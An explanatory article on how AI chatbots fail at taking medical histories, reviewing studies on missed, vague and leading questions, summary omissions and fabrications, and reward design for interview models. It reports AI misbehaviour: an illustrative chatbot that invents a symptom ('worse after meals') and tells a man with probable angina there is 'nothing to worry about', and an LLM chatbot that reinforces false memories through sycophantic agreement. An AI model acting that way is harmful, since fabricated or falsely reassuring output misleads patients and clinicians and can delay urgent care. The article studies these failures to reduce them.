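# How AI systems fail when they take a patient's medical history

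## What a clinical history is and how an AI system takes one

History taking is the part of a medical consultation in which a clinician asks the patient about the present complaint, past illness, medicines, allergies, and family and social circumstances. AI systems now do some of this questioning, either before the patient meets a clinician or instead of that meeting. The newer systems use a large language model (LLM), which is an AI system trained on text to produce the next turn of a conversation. At the end, the system usually writes a summary for whoever decides on care. Because that person was not at the interview, a missed question or an error in the summary can affect the decision without being noticed.

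### The parts of a history

Medical students learn to take a history in a fairly fixed order. *The Medical Interview*, a 1990 textbook chapter by Lichstein, starts with the chief complaint, the problem that brought the patient in. The history of the present illness follows and covers everything, recent or old, that bears on that complaint. Past medical history covers earlier illnesses, operations, injuries, allergies and drug sensitivities. Family history is mainly about heritable disease, and social history covers work, daily activities, relationships, money, smoking and alcohol. The review of systems comes last and is a quick checklist of symptoms across the whole body, meant to find problems the patient has not thought to mention. Where a fact belongs depends on the complaint. For example, a father's heart attack is family history in a patient with a sprained wrist, but part of the present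 illness in a patient with new chest pain.

Lichstein wants the interviewer to learn seven things about each major symptom of the present illness, a list he takes from George Engel: its timing, location, quality, quantity, the setting in which it occurs, what makes it better or worse, and what accompanies it. These details distinguish conditions that share a name in everyday speech. Angina, chest discomfort that occurs when the heart muscle gets too little blood, lasts minutes, while the pain of a broken rib lasts days. Some details are red flags, facts that point to a dangerous condition. An interviewer should always ask about the red flags for a given complaint.

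Physicians rely heavily on the history because it often settles the diagnosis before any examination or test. In *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis*, Hampton, Harrison and colleagues (1975) asked physicians in an outpatient clinic to record the diagnosis proposed in the general practitioner's referral letter, then their own diagnosis after taking the history and again after the physical examination. Two months later, the researchers compared these entries with the diagnosis the clinic had finally accepted. In 66 of 80 new patients, the letter and the history had been enough to reach that diagnosis. The examination helped in seven patients and laboratory tests in another seven.

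The referral letter contributed to many of those diagnoses. The general practitioner's diagnosis never changed in 37 patients, and the history changed it in 34. Hampton and colleagues also confined their finding to non-urgent referrals, since physical signs may matter most in an emergency. Both limits matter for AI interviews because the person typing may have no referral letter and may well have an emergency, and a chatbot cannot listen to their chest.

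### From questionnaires to chatbots

Forms and computers were used to take medical histories long before LLMs. In 1949 physicians at Cornell published the Cornell Medical Index, a paper form with 195 yes-or-no questions that patients filled in alone, and in 1966 Warner Slack and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin reported using a computer to question patients about their allergies. Branching questionnaires on tablets and websites descend from these. Vaira, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-First Framework for AI-Enabled Anamnesis in Head and Neck Surgery*, reviewed 50 studies of digital history taking and found that questionnaires before a visit were generally workable and acceptable to patients. Symptom checkers, which also suggest a diagnosis or a level of care, varied widely in accuracy and raised more safety concerns. A rule-based questionnaire contains only the questions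 its designers wrote, which can be a strength or leave gaps. Thawinwisan (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking*, had volunteers play patients using a Japanese multiple-choice symptom checker, which covered on average 95% of the expected items on past illness and 4% of those on family history.

In an LLM interview, the model composes each question from the developers' instructions, called a prompt, and the conversation so far, instead of following a tree of prepared questions. AMIE, a research system from Google, is one example. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that interviewed 100 patients by text before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic.

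AMIE begins by establishing rapport and asking for basic details and the chief complaint, then moves to adaptive questions. Out of the patient's view, it keeps a running summary of the patient, a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of conditions that could explain the complaint), a list of gaps in its information and a draft management plan. It bases each question on the possible conditions and the gaps, and in the next phase it asks whatever would best distinguish between the remaining conditions. Before giving any opinion, it summarises the history for the patient and invites corrections. Lichstein recommends that human interviewers do the same, partly so the patient can check the facts and partly so the interviewer can see what is missing.

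AMIE then presents possible diagnoses, worded as topics to discuss with the physician, and answers questions until the patient is ready to stop. Afterwards it writes a summary. In the Boston study, the physician received the summary and the full transcript before the appointment, then saw the patient and decided on care.

Simpler designs leave out most of these components. The fuller version of Thawinwisan's own chatbot, built at Kyoto University on a small open model, used a prompt that set the order of topics: the main symptom and its features, associated symptoms, past illness, treatment, family history, and finally smoking and alcohol. The model was instructed to ask one question at a time and to end the conversation once it had enough information. The software also cut every conversation off after 15 turns, but the prompt did not mention this limit. A model without that information cannot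 plan its questions to fit the limit, so it is most likely to miss the topics at the end of the list.

AMIE and the Kyoto chatbot both interview patients before a visit, and a physician will question the patient again. Other systems end by advising the patient to stay at home, book an appointment or go to an emergency department, and there may be no second interview. Many people also ask general-purpose chatbots about symptoms, but these have no particular instruction to take a history, so a user who asks what causes indigestion may get an answer without being asked anything first. The instructions make a measurable difference. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent designed to gather clinical context and prepare patients for a visit with a minimally prompted chatbot running on the same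 LLM. Across 866 conversations, patients and blinded clinicians both rated the agent higher.

In practice the categories overlap. In the hospital trial reported in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients who booked online received a link to a chatbot, on average a day before the visit. The chatbot asked about their symptoms but also interpreted their concerns and gave medical information. AMIE, too, names possible diagnoses days before some patients see a physician. A patient who likes what the chatbot says can cancel the appointment, so seeing a physician after a pre-visit interview is a weaker safeguard than the design suggests.

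### Where the interview fails

A hypothetical 58-year-old man books a routine appointment for "indigestion" and receives a link to a pre-visit chatbot. For three weeks he has felt tightness behind his breastbone when he walks uphill, and it goes within a few minutes if he stands still. His father had a heart attack at 54. Discomfort that comes with effort and goes with rest is typical of angina and needs prompt assessment when it is new, but it is easy to mistake for a stomach complaint. On the sample form that Hampton and colleagues printed in 1975, the physician gives six of ten confidence points to angina and four to hiatus hernia, a common cause of heartburn.

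The chatbot asks what brings him in. He writes that he has had indigestion for about three weeks, mostly when walking up the hill from the station, and that antacids have not helped. The chatbot asks what it feels like, and he replies, "Sort of tight, hard to describe." It thanks him and moves on to the next question: "You're not having any chest pain, are you?" He answers no, because he would not call it a pain. The chatbot asks about medicines and smoking, then tells him, "This sounds like acid reflux, which is common and nothing to worry about. Your doctor can go over it at your appointment." The summary for the physician reads: "58-year-old man with three weeks of indigestion, worse after meals. No relief from antacids. No chest pain."

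That short exchange contains six different failures.

| Failure | Definition | Where it arises | In this conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed question | The system never asks for a relevant fact | Choice of questions | Whether the feeling stops when he rests; heart disease in the family |
| Unclarified answer | A vague or partial answer gets no follow-up question | Adaptive questioning | "Sort of tight, hard to describe" |
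| Leading question | The wording suggests the expected answer | Wording of questions | "You're not having any chest pain, are you?" |
| Omission | The summary leaves out a relevant fact that the patient stated | Written summary | The hill and the tightness |
| Fabrication | Nothing the patient said supports a statement in the conversation or summary | Read-back or written summary | "Worse after meals" |
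| False reassurance | The system tells or implies to the patient that a problem is not serious or urgent, and the information gathered does not justify it | Any message to the patient, most often the last | "Nothing to worry about" |

Comparing the summary with the transcript reveals omissions and fabrications. A missed question appears in neither document, so only a reader who already knows what the interviewer should have asked will notice it. A leading question is worse in one respect, because it produces something that looks like a finding. Clinicians call "no chest pain" a pertinent negative, an absence that helps rule out a disease, and a physician may rely on it.

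Lichstein warns students about several of these traps. His example of a leading question is nearly the same as the chatbot's, but it asks about the stomach instead of the chest. He advises against treating a "tightness" as a "pain", since the patient's exact words matter. When a patient reports "esophagitis", which is a label like "indigestion", he tells the interviewer to ask what she actually feels before accepting it.

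Reading the summary back would have let the man correct "worse after meals". It would have helped less with the missed questions, because he had no reason to think that his father's heart was related to his stomach.

False reassurance has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. It depends on whether the statement was justified when it was made, so the chatbot's last message would still count even if tests later showed that the man did have reflux. The likely harm is under-triage, which means directing a patient to less urgent care than the condition needs, in this case by leaving the man with a routine appointment.

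### How physicians compare

Physicians make many of these errors too, so an AI system should be judged against their everyday practice. The best-known figures are about interruptions. In *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda*, Singh Ospina, Phillips and colleagues studied recordings of 112 visits, mostly in Minnesota and Wisconsin. Clinicians elicited the patient's reasons for the visit in only 40 of them, and in 27 of those 40 they interrupted the answer, after a median of 11 seconds. Earlier studies had found average times to interruption of 18, 23 and 16.5 seconds.

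Mohammed and Yeung (2019) objected that at least half of the patients should have stated their concern before they were interrupted, since patients whom nobody interrupted finished in a median of 6 seconds. The objection is weaker than it looks, because that median comes from just 13 visits, and Singh Ospina and colleagues suspect that many of those patients were simply saying they had no concerns. A patient with a longer story also gives the clinician more time to interrupt.

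What counts as an interruption probably matters more than how many seconds pass before it. Singh Ospina and colleagues counted requests such as "tell me more about this pain" if the patient never returned to the original account. *Physicians' and Patients' Interruptions in Clinical Practice*, by Plug, van Dulmen and colleagues, separated cooperative interruptions, such as a request to clarify, from intrusive ones that change the subject. In 84 Dutch consultations, the physician interrupted first in 56%, after 36 seconds on average, and 89% of these first interruptions were cooperative. So physicians do interrupt early, but their interruptions often serve as good follow-up questions. In the American recordings, 59% of the interruptions were closed questions. A text chatbot cannot talk over anyone, but it can have a similar effect by answering the patient's first message with a narrow yes-or-no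 question.

Notes written by human clinicians contain many omissions and fabrications, in the sense used above. Weiner (2024) compared transcripts of 49 primary care visits at US veterans' clinics with the notes that clinicians wrote afterwards. Reviewers found the patient's own biomedical concerns adequately recorded in only 15 notes. Psychosocial matters appeared in 92% of notes when the clinician had raised them and 45% when the patient had. Nearly half of the notes contained information that the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but could not. Weiner suspects that the cause is templates, which fill a note with ready-made text that nobody then checks. In an earlier study that Weiner describes, actors with hidden recorders made 105 visits to physicians. The physicians' notes left out 455 findings and included 181 false ones, or roughly four and two per visit.

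Fewer studies directly compare how clinicians and AI systems question patients. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), clinicians and an LLM each interviewed simulated patients (software that answers from a written case). The clinicians left 50% of the evaluation fields unclear or unaddressed, and the LLM left 22%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the clinician figure comes from a handful of clinicians and 16 interviews, with wide variation among them.

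### Right diagnosis, poor interview

A correct diagnosis does not show that the interview was thorough, because reaching one often takes very little interviewing. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) examined 119 primary care encounters. Physicians produced the correct hypothesis from the chief complaint alone in 78% of cases, and the rest of the history added another 16%. They still had to eliminate alternatives before reaching a conclusion, but a system that put its first guess at the top of the list and asked nothing more could score well on such cases if graded only on the diagnosis.

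If the chatbot had ranked angina as the most likely diagnosis as soon as the 58-year-old mentioned the hill, it would have been right. But the physician still wouldn't know about the patient's father, or whether the tightness had started to come on at rest, which can turn an urgent referral into an emergency.

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Note2Chat*, argue that most work on LLM history taking has this bias towards the final diagnosis and neglects the completeness of the history. They trained a model with a score meant to correct it. For a conversation of $T$ turns,

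$$R = \text{Recall} + \frac{\text{Recall}}{\text{Recall}_{\max}}\left(1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{K}\right) - \frac{\alpha T}{2}$$

Recall is the share of the findings in the patient's real medical note that the questions brought out, and $\text{Recall}_{\max}$ is the highest recall among the generated conversations. Rank is the place of the true diagnosis on the model's list of $K = 5$. The fraction in the middle discounts lucky guesses, and the last term, weighted by $\alpha$, penalises long interviews. For example, if two conversations both put the right diagnosis first and $\text{Recall}_{\max}$ is 0.8, the one with a recall of 0.8 scores 1.6 before the length penalty, while the one with a recall of 0.2 scores 0.4.

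A good interview can also end in a wrong diagnosis, because some diseases leave no sign in the history. Among Hampton and colleagues' 80 patients, two had myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and doctors needed laboratory tests to find it. Another patient, whose history and examination both suggested a peptic ulcer, had a normal barium X-ray and was eventually diagnosed with depression. More questions would not necessarily have changed those first impressions. Thawinwisan similarly points out that covering more of a checklist does not by itself mean better diagnosis or safer care.

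The *Note2Chat* score gives a whole conversation zero if the true diagnosis falls outside the top five, however much the questions brought out. That may be a reasonable way to train a diagnostician, but if the system hands its history to a physician, the score gives no credit for a complete history from which the physician could reach a different conclusion.

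## How the next question is chosen and worded

After every answer, an interviewer has to decide whether to stop and, if not, what to ask next. Zhou and colleagues treated history taking as a sequence of these choices when they trained their model. At each turn, the model has only the chief complaint and the conversation so far. It can ask a follow-up question or end the interview and give a ranked list of diagnoses. We can use decision theory to compare these options, and the same calculations show the loss from a missed or leading question.

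### What a question is worth

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the patient has condition $i$, given everything said so far. The standard measure of the interviewer's uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

$$H(C) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one condition is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question $q$ is the average drop in entropy once the patient has answered, taken over the possible answers $a$:

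$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(C) - \sum_a P(a \mid q)\, H(C \mid a)$$

If every patient would give the same answer whatever was wrong with them, the gain is zero.

Information gain treats all confusions alike. Mistaking reflux for a pulled muscle counts as much as mistaking angina for reflux, although only one of these errors is likely to kill anybody. The value of a question corrects for this by counting harm. If $L(d, C)$ is the harm of decision $d$ for a patient with condition $C$, then

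$$V(q) = \min_d \mathbb{E}[L(d, C)] - \sum_a P(a \mid q)\, \min_d \mathbb{E}[L(d, C) \mid a]$$

The first term is the expected harm of the best decision available now, and the second is the expected harm of the best decision after hearing the answer. A question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same decision.

In principle, the interviewer should stop when no remaining question is worth the patient's time and patience, but it can stop too early if it judges each remaining question on its own. Learning that chest tightness comes on with walking may not change the plan, and learning that it goes away with rest may not either, but together the two answers describe angina. This is one good reason to keep a fixed list of red flags for each complaint and to work through it even when the diagnosis seems settled.

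### The "indigestion" case in numbers

Suppose the 58-year-old man had written only "indigestion" and had not mentioned the hill. Suppose also that 10% of patients who write this have heart disease. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The chatbot asks a neutral question: "Does walking or climbing stairs bring it on?" The question has a sensitivity of 0.90, so 90% of patients with heart disease answer yes, and a specificity of 0.80, so 80% of patients without it answer no. By Bayes' rule, a "no" leaves a risk of

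$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.10}{0.10 \times 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.01}{0.73} \approx 1.4\%$$

Suppose the chatbot asks, "It's not brought on by walking, is it?" Some patients with heart disease accept the suggestion and say no, so the sensitivity drops to 0.60. Fewer patients without it say yes, so the specificity rises to 0.95. A "no" now leaves a risk of 0.04/0.895, or about 4.5%. If the chatbot never asks, the risk stays at 10%.

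| Per 1,000 patients | Neutral question | Leading question | Never asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, answers "yes" | 90 | 60 | – |
| Heart disease, answers "no" | 10 | 40 | – |
| No heart disease, answers "yes" | 180 | 45 | – |
| No heart disease, answers "no" | 720 | 855 | – |
| Risk after a "no" | 1.4% | 4.5% | 10% |
| Expected information gain | 0.145 bits | 0.130 bits | 0 |

The two wordings have nearly the same information gain. A "yes" despite the leading question is strong evidence of heart disease (a risk of 57%, compared with 33% after a "yes" to the neutral question), which nearly makes up for the weaker evidence from a "no".

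Suppose that leaving a patient with heart disease on a routine appointment causes 50 units of harm, and an unnecessary urgent assessment causes 1. Urgent assessment is then the better choice whenever the risk of heart disease is above about 2%. A "no" to the neutral question brings the risk below that threshold, so the chatbot can safely leave those patients on a routine appointment and send only the others for urgent assessment. The total harm is 680 units per 1,000 patients, compared with 900 if everyone is sent for urgent assessment without being asked. After a "no" to the leading question, the risk is still above the threshold, so urgent assessment is the better choice whatever the patient answers, and asking the question doesn't reduce harm.

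It can also do damage. A physician who reads "not brought on by exertion" in a summary has no way of telling how the chatbot asked. If the physician treats the answer as a reply to a neutral question and leaves those patients on routine appointments, the cost rises to 2,045 units, more than twice the cost of asking nothing and assessing everyone. (Asking nothing and assessing nobody would still be worse, at 5,000.)

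Different invented numbers would give a different gap. A "no" to the leading question is weaker evidence as long as the leading wording increases "no" answers by a larger factor among sick patients than among healthy ones. Here the share saying no quadruples among sick patients, from 10% to 40%, and rises from 80% to 95% among healthy patients.

### Why models settle early

An LLM normally generates its next message from patterns learned in training and the instructions in its prompt, without calculating any of this. Several features of ordinary training make it more likely to commit to a diagnosis early.

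Much of the medical text that models learn from describes finished cases. An exam question or a discharge note sets out the relevant facts and then the diagnosis, so models get little training in noticing missing facts. The standard tests also present finished cases. When Zhou and colleagues had existing models interview simulated patients, an 8-billion-parameter medical model called HuatuoGPT-o1 averaged two turns per conversation. It elicited 0.1% of the findings in the patients' notes. Its diagnoses were based on little more than the chief complaint, and 19% of them were correct.

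Turning finished notes into conversations only partly solves the problem. In the dialogues that Zhou and colleagues generated from hospital notes, the doctor sometimes inferred symptoms the patient had not yet mentioned, and almost every question produced a useful answer, which happens less often with real patients. The researchers had another LLM revise the dialogues. They then had their model question a simulated patient and added the more successful of these less tidy conversations to the training data.

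Rewarding only the final diagnosis adds to the problem, because a lucky early guess then gets the same reward as a correct diagnosis after a full interview. In *DOCTOR-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Doctor-R1, to interview simulated patients, and measured its diagnostic accuracy and its coverage, a score for how much of the relevant information its questions reached. After five turns it had 58% accuracy and 32% coverage. Five more turns raised coverage to 38%, but accuracy only to 60%. If the reward depended on the diagnosis alone, those last five turns would add almost nothing to it, and even a small penalty for length would make it better for the model to stop.

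Zhou and colleagues tried to fix this by scoring each turn separately. A question earns 1 point if it brings out a new relevant finding and 0 if it does not. Ending the interview earns

$$\text{Recall}_t \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{rank}_t}{5}\right)$$

where $\text{Recall}_t$ is the share of findings gathered so far and $\text{rank}_t$ is the position of the true diagnosis on the model's list. Suppose the model has gathered half the findings and puts the right diagnosis first. Stopping earns 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so another question is the better bet if it has more than a 40% chance of bringing out something new. With every finding gathered, stopping earns 0.8. The bar for asking rises as the history fills up, which gives the model a reason both to continue and eventually to finish.

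The model trained this way gathered 46% of the findings in an average of 17 turns and ranked the right diagnosis first in 70% of cases. GPT-4o, an older general model from OpenAI, gathered 33% in 23 turns and ranked the right diagnosis first in 49%. A version that Zhou and colleagues trained with scores for whole conversations gathered 55%, more than the turn-by-turn version, but it took 27 turns and ranked the right diagnosis first less often, in 62% of cases. These results all come from simulated patients with just ten conditions. The turn-by-turn score also still measures information rather than harm, because a trivial detail from the note earns the same point as a red flag.

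### Getting a model to ask

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what to ask about. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test of medical conversations, the prompt for the simulated family doctor tells the model to screen for red flags, pregnancy, medicines and allergies, and to raise one topic at a time. But the model still has to work out which red flags belong to the complaint, and if it had settled on reflux too early, it would not use the knowledge it needs to do that.

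Another approach has the model withhold its answer when its confidence is low. MediQ, a 2024 benchmark by Li, Balachandran and colleagues, turned medical exam questions into conversations in which the model saw only part of the case and had to ask for the rest. Before each turn, the model assessed whether its confidence was high enough to answer, and asked a question if it was not. This is clearly better than stopping whenever the text happens to reach a diagnosis, but a model can be confident enough to answer when it is still unsafe to stop asking questions. In the worked example, a model that gave a 90% probability that the man did not have heart disease would have been correctly calibrated, and it would have passed a 90% confidence threshold before asking about exertion.

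FollowupQ, described in *Follow-up Question Generation For Enhanced Patient-Provider Conversations* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to taking harm into account. It writes follow-up questions to messages that patients send to their clinic through an online portal, where a clinician wants to ask everything at once. The system uses several copies of an LLM, each with a different job. Some pick out relevant parts of the medical history and the medication list. Others look for vague statements, unclear timing or treatments the patient may have tried at home. One group lists the best-case and worst-case explanations for the symptoms and writes questions to rule out each one.

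The researchers compared the generated questions with those clinicians had sent in reply to 150 real messages. FollowupQ covered 62% of the clinicians' questions on average, against 40% when the same small model was simply asked for 40 questions. Most of FollowupQ's performance came from the component that tried to rule out the worst case, which suggests that the clinicians too chose questions partly by how harmful it would be to miss something.

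FollowupQ needed about 36 questions per message to reach that figure, while the clinicians had asked an average of 3.4. The score does not penalise extra questions, on the reasonable grounds that a busy clinician may have left out useful ones, but a patient would still have to answer every question. Coverage fell to 57% when Gatto and colleagues removed duplicates, which left 22 questions, and to 42% when they had the model pick the ten most important. Including a good question somewhere in a long list appears to be much easier than choosing the ten best.

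For 34% of messages, FollowupQ's list included every question the clinician had asked. This is the basis for the headline claim that FollowupQ reduces clinicians' follow-up messages by 34%. But a clinician would save a message only if the patient answered the whole list, and Gatto and colleagues did not test that with patients.

Doctor-R1 includes safety in the reward. After each turn, another LLM scores the model's reply from −5 to +5 on eight qualities, including safety, reasoning, accuracy, information gathering and empathy. A negative safety score sets the turn's reward to −1, regardless of the other scores. If safety isn't negative but reasoning or accuracy is, the reward is −0.75. Otherwise, the reward is a weighted average of the scores, scaled so that a perfect turn earns 1. A separate reward at the end depends on the diagnosis.

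This arrangement protects patients better from bad advice than from questions that go unasked. Lai and colleagues define the safety score in terms of harmful advice and unsafe recommendations. Information gathering has its own score, with a weight of 0.8 out of 6.2 and no automatic penalty. By their formula, a turn with the worst possible score for information gathering and perfect scores for everything else would still earn 0.74. Failing to ask about a red flag would bring the severe penalty only if the grading model scored the omission as unsafe or as bad reasoning.

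The results on MAQuE, a benchmark with simulated patients and a machine grader (an LLM that scores the conversations), fit this reading.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Coverage | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, the starting model | 49.0% | 33.5% | 43.2 |
| Doctor-R1 without the turn-by-turn reward | 52.0% | 36.1% | 63.2 |
| Doctor-R1 | 60.0% | 38.5% | 93.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.0% | 46.0% | 75.2 |
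| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 29.5% | 47.8 |

The turn-by-turn reward raised Doctor-R1's empathy score by 31 points but its coverage of the patient's history by only 2. GPT-5, the most accurate of the five models, had the lowest coverage. These are 2025 models and newer ones may do better, but the table shows why neither accuracy nor empathy should be used as a measure of thoroughness.

### What wording does to answers

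These methods all concern what to ask, not how to word it. In the best-known clinical experiment on wording, *Reducing Patients' Unmet Concerns in Primary Care* (Heritage, Robinson and colleagues, 2007), 20 family physicians in the United States added a question near the start of the visit. Some asked whether there was "anything else" the patient wanted to address, and others asked whether there was "something else". Patients had listed their concerns on a form beforehand, so the researchers could count those that never came up. Asking about "something else" cut the number of unmet concerns by 78% compared with ordinary visits, while asking about "anything else" had no statistically detectable effect.

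Heritage and colleagues proposed a grammatical explanation. English speakers tend to use "any" in negative sentences ("I don't have any") and "some" in positive ones, so "anything else?" leans slightly towards a "no". Hardly anyone would recognise it as a leading question, and developers can easily put it into a chatbot. In *Beyond the Waiting Room*, Li, Gross and colleagues gave a pre-visit chatbot a script that asks, "Do you have anything else you want to mention about your medical symptoms?" The word would be easy to change. It is unknown whether the change would have the same effect in a typed conversation, but this would be easy to test.

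A chatbot can also influence an answer after the patient has given it. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* by showing 200 mock witnesses a silent security video of an armed robbery. A control group then went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained something false. One asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. The questions came in an online form, from a chatbot with a fixed script, or from an LLM chatbot that also commented on each answer.

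| Group | False memories on the five items, immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| LLM chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The form and the scripted chatbot did not differ significantly in how many false memories they produced, so the chat format alone probably had little effect. The LLM chatbot produced significantly more than either. Its prompt told it to agree with the participant and reinforce the answer, and it enthusiastically confirmed that the camera existed and explained how useful the detail would be to the investigation. The researchers wrote the misleading questions, so the experiment measures the effect of agreement and elaboration, not how often an LLM would ask a misleading question on its own.

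Unlike these witnesses, patients are describing their own bodies and can often check a suggestion against what they feel now. They have less to check against when the question is about the past, such as whether the pain started before or after a meal three weeks ago. A pre-visit chatbot that replies "that's helpful, so it tends to follow meals" is doing a mild version of what the police chatbot did. The results after one week suggest that if an interview plants a false detail, the patient may sincerely repeat it to the physician a few days later, and the second interview will seem to confirm the first.

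Direct measurements of how often clinical LLMs ask leading questions are very hard to find. Researchers have mostly studied the reverse case, in which the patient leads the model. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, looks at questions that invite the model to agree, such as whether a drug will work for a condition. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) tests how positive and negative framing of patients' questions changes a model's answers. Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, could plausibly also affect how a model words its own questions. A patient who opens with "it's just indigestion" has already proposed a diagnosis, and a sycophantic model might phrase its questions to fit, though this is a guess.

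Counting leading questions would be fairly simple, because reviewers could label the wording of each question in existing transcripts. Measuring the harm they cause is harder. A simulated patient usually answers from a case record, so if the record lists chest tightness on exertion, the software may well report it whichever answer the question suggests. A test of leading questions needs people, or at least simulated patients that developers have made suggestible.

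### Vague answers in a walk-in clinic

The evidence on follow-up questions is better. *A Comparative Analysis of Information Gathering by Chatbots, Questionnaires, and Humans* (Li, Tauseef and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 45 patients at a walk-in clinic near Toronto to one of three kinds of interview. Thirteen answered a fixed questionnaire, 16 talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4, and 16 talked to a licensed health professional posing as a chatbot. All three interviews were based on the same 15 questions, but GPT-4 and the professional could reword, reorder or skip them and add their own. Two researchers then judged each reply, calling it satisfactory only if it was clear, detailed, informative and relevant.

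After any follow-up questions, 80% of answers to the questionnaire were satisfactory, compared with 88% of answers to GPT-4 and 92% of answers to the professional. Only the difference between the professional and the questionnaire was statistically significant. GPT-4 improved on the questionnaire mostly by rewording questions to take account of earlier answers. For example, when the questionnaire asked about symptoms, a patient who had already given "ear pain" as the reason for the visit answered "I am having ear pain". GPT-4 asked another patient what symptoms their insect bite was causing, and the patient reported a rash, itching and swelling.

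GPT-4 was much worse than the professional interviewer at following up on inadequate answers. It followed up on 8 of 37 unsatisfactory answers, while the professional followed up on 22 of 41. For unclear answers specifically, the counts were 1 of 20 and 9 of 15. In a medical history, a comparable answer would be "sort of tight, hard to describe". Follow-up questions from either interviewer nearly always got a satisfactory answer, so GPT-4's failure was in not asking them. Its prompt had explicitly told it to follow up whenever a response was vague.

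One patient came in with brown patches on the face and a loss of balance after a car accident, then mentioned body pain from fibromyalgia, depression and anxiety. GPT-4 asked for a single discomfort rating for everything, and the patient answered 6. It then asked how long the patches and the balance problem had lasted, and the patient answered "2 years". That answer could apply to either symptom or both, which matters because a recent loss of balance after an accident is very different from an old one. In a similar situation, the professional proposed going through the problems one at a time.

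The professional also asked 26 follow-up questions after answers that were already satisfactory, and GPT-4 asked one. For example, a patient said their lower back pain was severe after standing for a while. The professional asked whether it also hurt at rest, and learned that the pain was there on waking too. The man with "indigestion" needed the same kind of question. The professional got no credit for these follow-ups because the scoring was based on the form of the answers, so the four-percentage-point gap between GPT-4 and the professional probably understates the difference in the histories they took.

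The same limitation affects the "anything else" questions. A plain "no" is scored as a clear and relevant answer, even if the patient had another concern and didn't mention it. Most of the patients were also under 35 and comfortable with technology. The professionals had lapses too. When one patient described the family's medical conditions as "too many to list", the professional replied "Alright" and moved on to hospital stays. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models may follow up far more often. Still, a written instruction to clarify vague answers was not enough to make GPT-4 do so, and developers should check their own systems' transcripts before assuming that such an instruction works.

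### One topic at a time

How developers deliver the instructions also affects the questions. Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues built a voice interviewer for people with suspected dementia, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5. They described it in *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) and presented the results at the SIGDIAL conference as *Towards Conversational Patient History-Taking* (2026). Dementia specialists had prepared scripts for about 30 topics, each with a main question and several follow-ups. For 15 participants, the model received all the scripts at once. For the other 15, it received them one at a time, getting the next only after signalling that the topic was finished.

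The first version of the scripts relied on yes-or-no questions, which drew short answers with few examples from the first five participants. Before the comparison began, the team rewrote the scripts to start with open questions and left those five people out of the analysis. In the new version, anyone who answers "no" to the question about memory problems is then asked about concrete signs, such as misplacing things or relying on notes. This is a sensible safeguard against a false "no", particularly from patients whose condition may keep them from noticing their symptoms.

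Most participants had a second interview, with a specialist who had not seen the first. Reviewers then used both transcripts to decide which symptoms each person had.

| | All scripts at once | One script at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms correctly identified as present | 78.7% | 87.6% |
| Core symptoms discussed but left unclear (median) | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Core symptoms never discussed (median) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
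| Median length | 39 minutes | 62 minutes |

When the model had one script at a time, it asked more clarifying questions and recovered better from misunderstandings, but it also missed more topics. All of these differences are uncertain. The confidence intervals for the symptoms identified overlap, and the differences in unclear and undiscussed symptoms were not statistically significant. The study had no prespecified primary outcome, and Breithaupt and colleagues present it as a source of hypotheses.

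The trade-off is clearer in the transcripts than in the percentages. When given all the scripts, the model tended to ask several questions in one turn. In one real clinical interview, it clarified that the question was about recent changes in empathy, asked the leading question "Is your answer still no?" and then, without waiting for a reply, asked whether the participant had become more open to scams.

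Across all the interviews, the reviewers found no case where a participant reported a symptom to the AI that later proved to be absent. The AI's errors were symptoms that participants had denied but that were present. Questions that lead people towards "no" would produce this pattern, but it could also have other causes. Some relatives held back in front of the patient and spoke more freely to the specialist, and the first interview may have prompted people to remember more before the second.

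Giving the model one script at a time caused a different problem, because the software moved on only when the model produced the phrase "move on to next topic". Sometimes the model got stuck because it didn't produce the phrase, and sometimes it repeated the phrase and skipped several topics. Across both versions, 11 of the 30 interviews ended early. Two patients gave up after more than an hour, and staff stopped two interviews because a clinic appointment was due. In the other seven, the model misread something in the conversation as a request to end the session.

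Breithaupt and colleagues suggest limiting the number of turns per topic and preventing the model from skipping several topics in a row. Ordinary software can enforce both rules from outside the model. The same software could store the list of red flags and prevent the interview from ending until the model has asked about each one.

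## Tests with simulated patients: the questions that go unasked

Testers can spot a question that the AI failed to ask only if they already know what the patient could have said. They know this when the patient is simulated, because the software playing the patient answers from a case the testers chose.

### How such a test works

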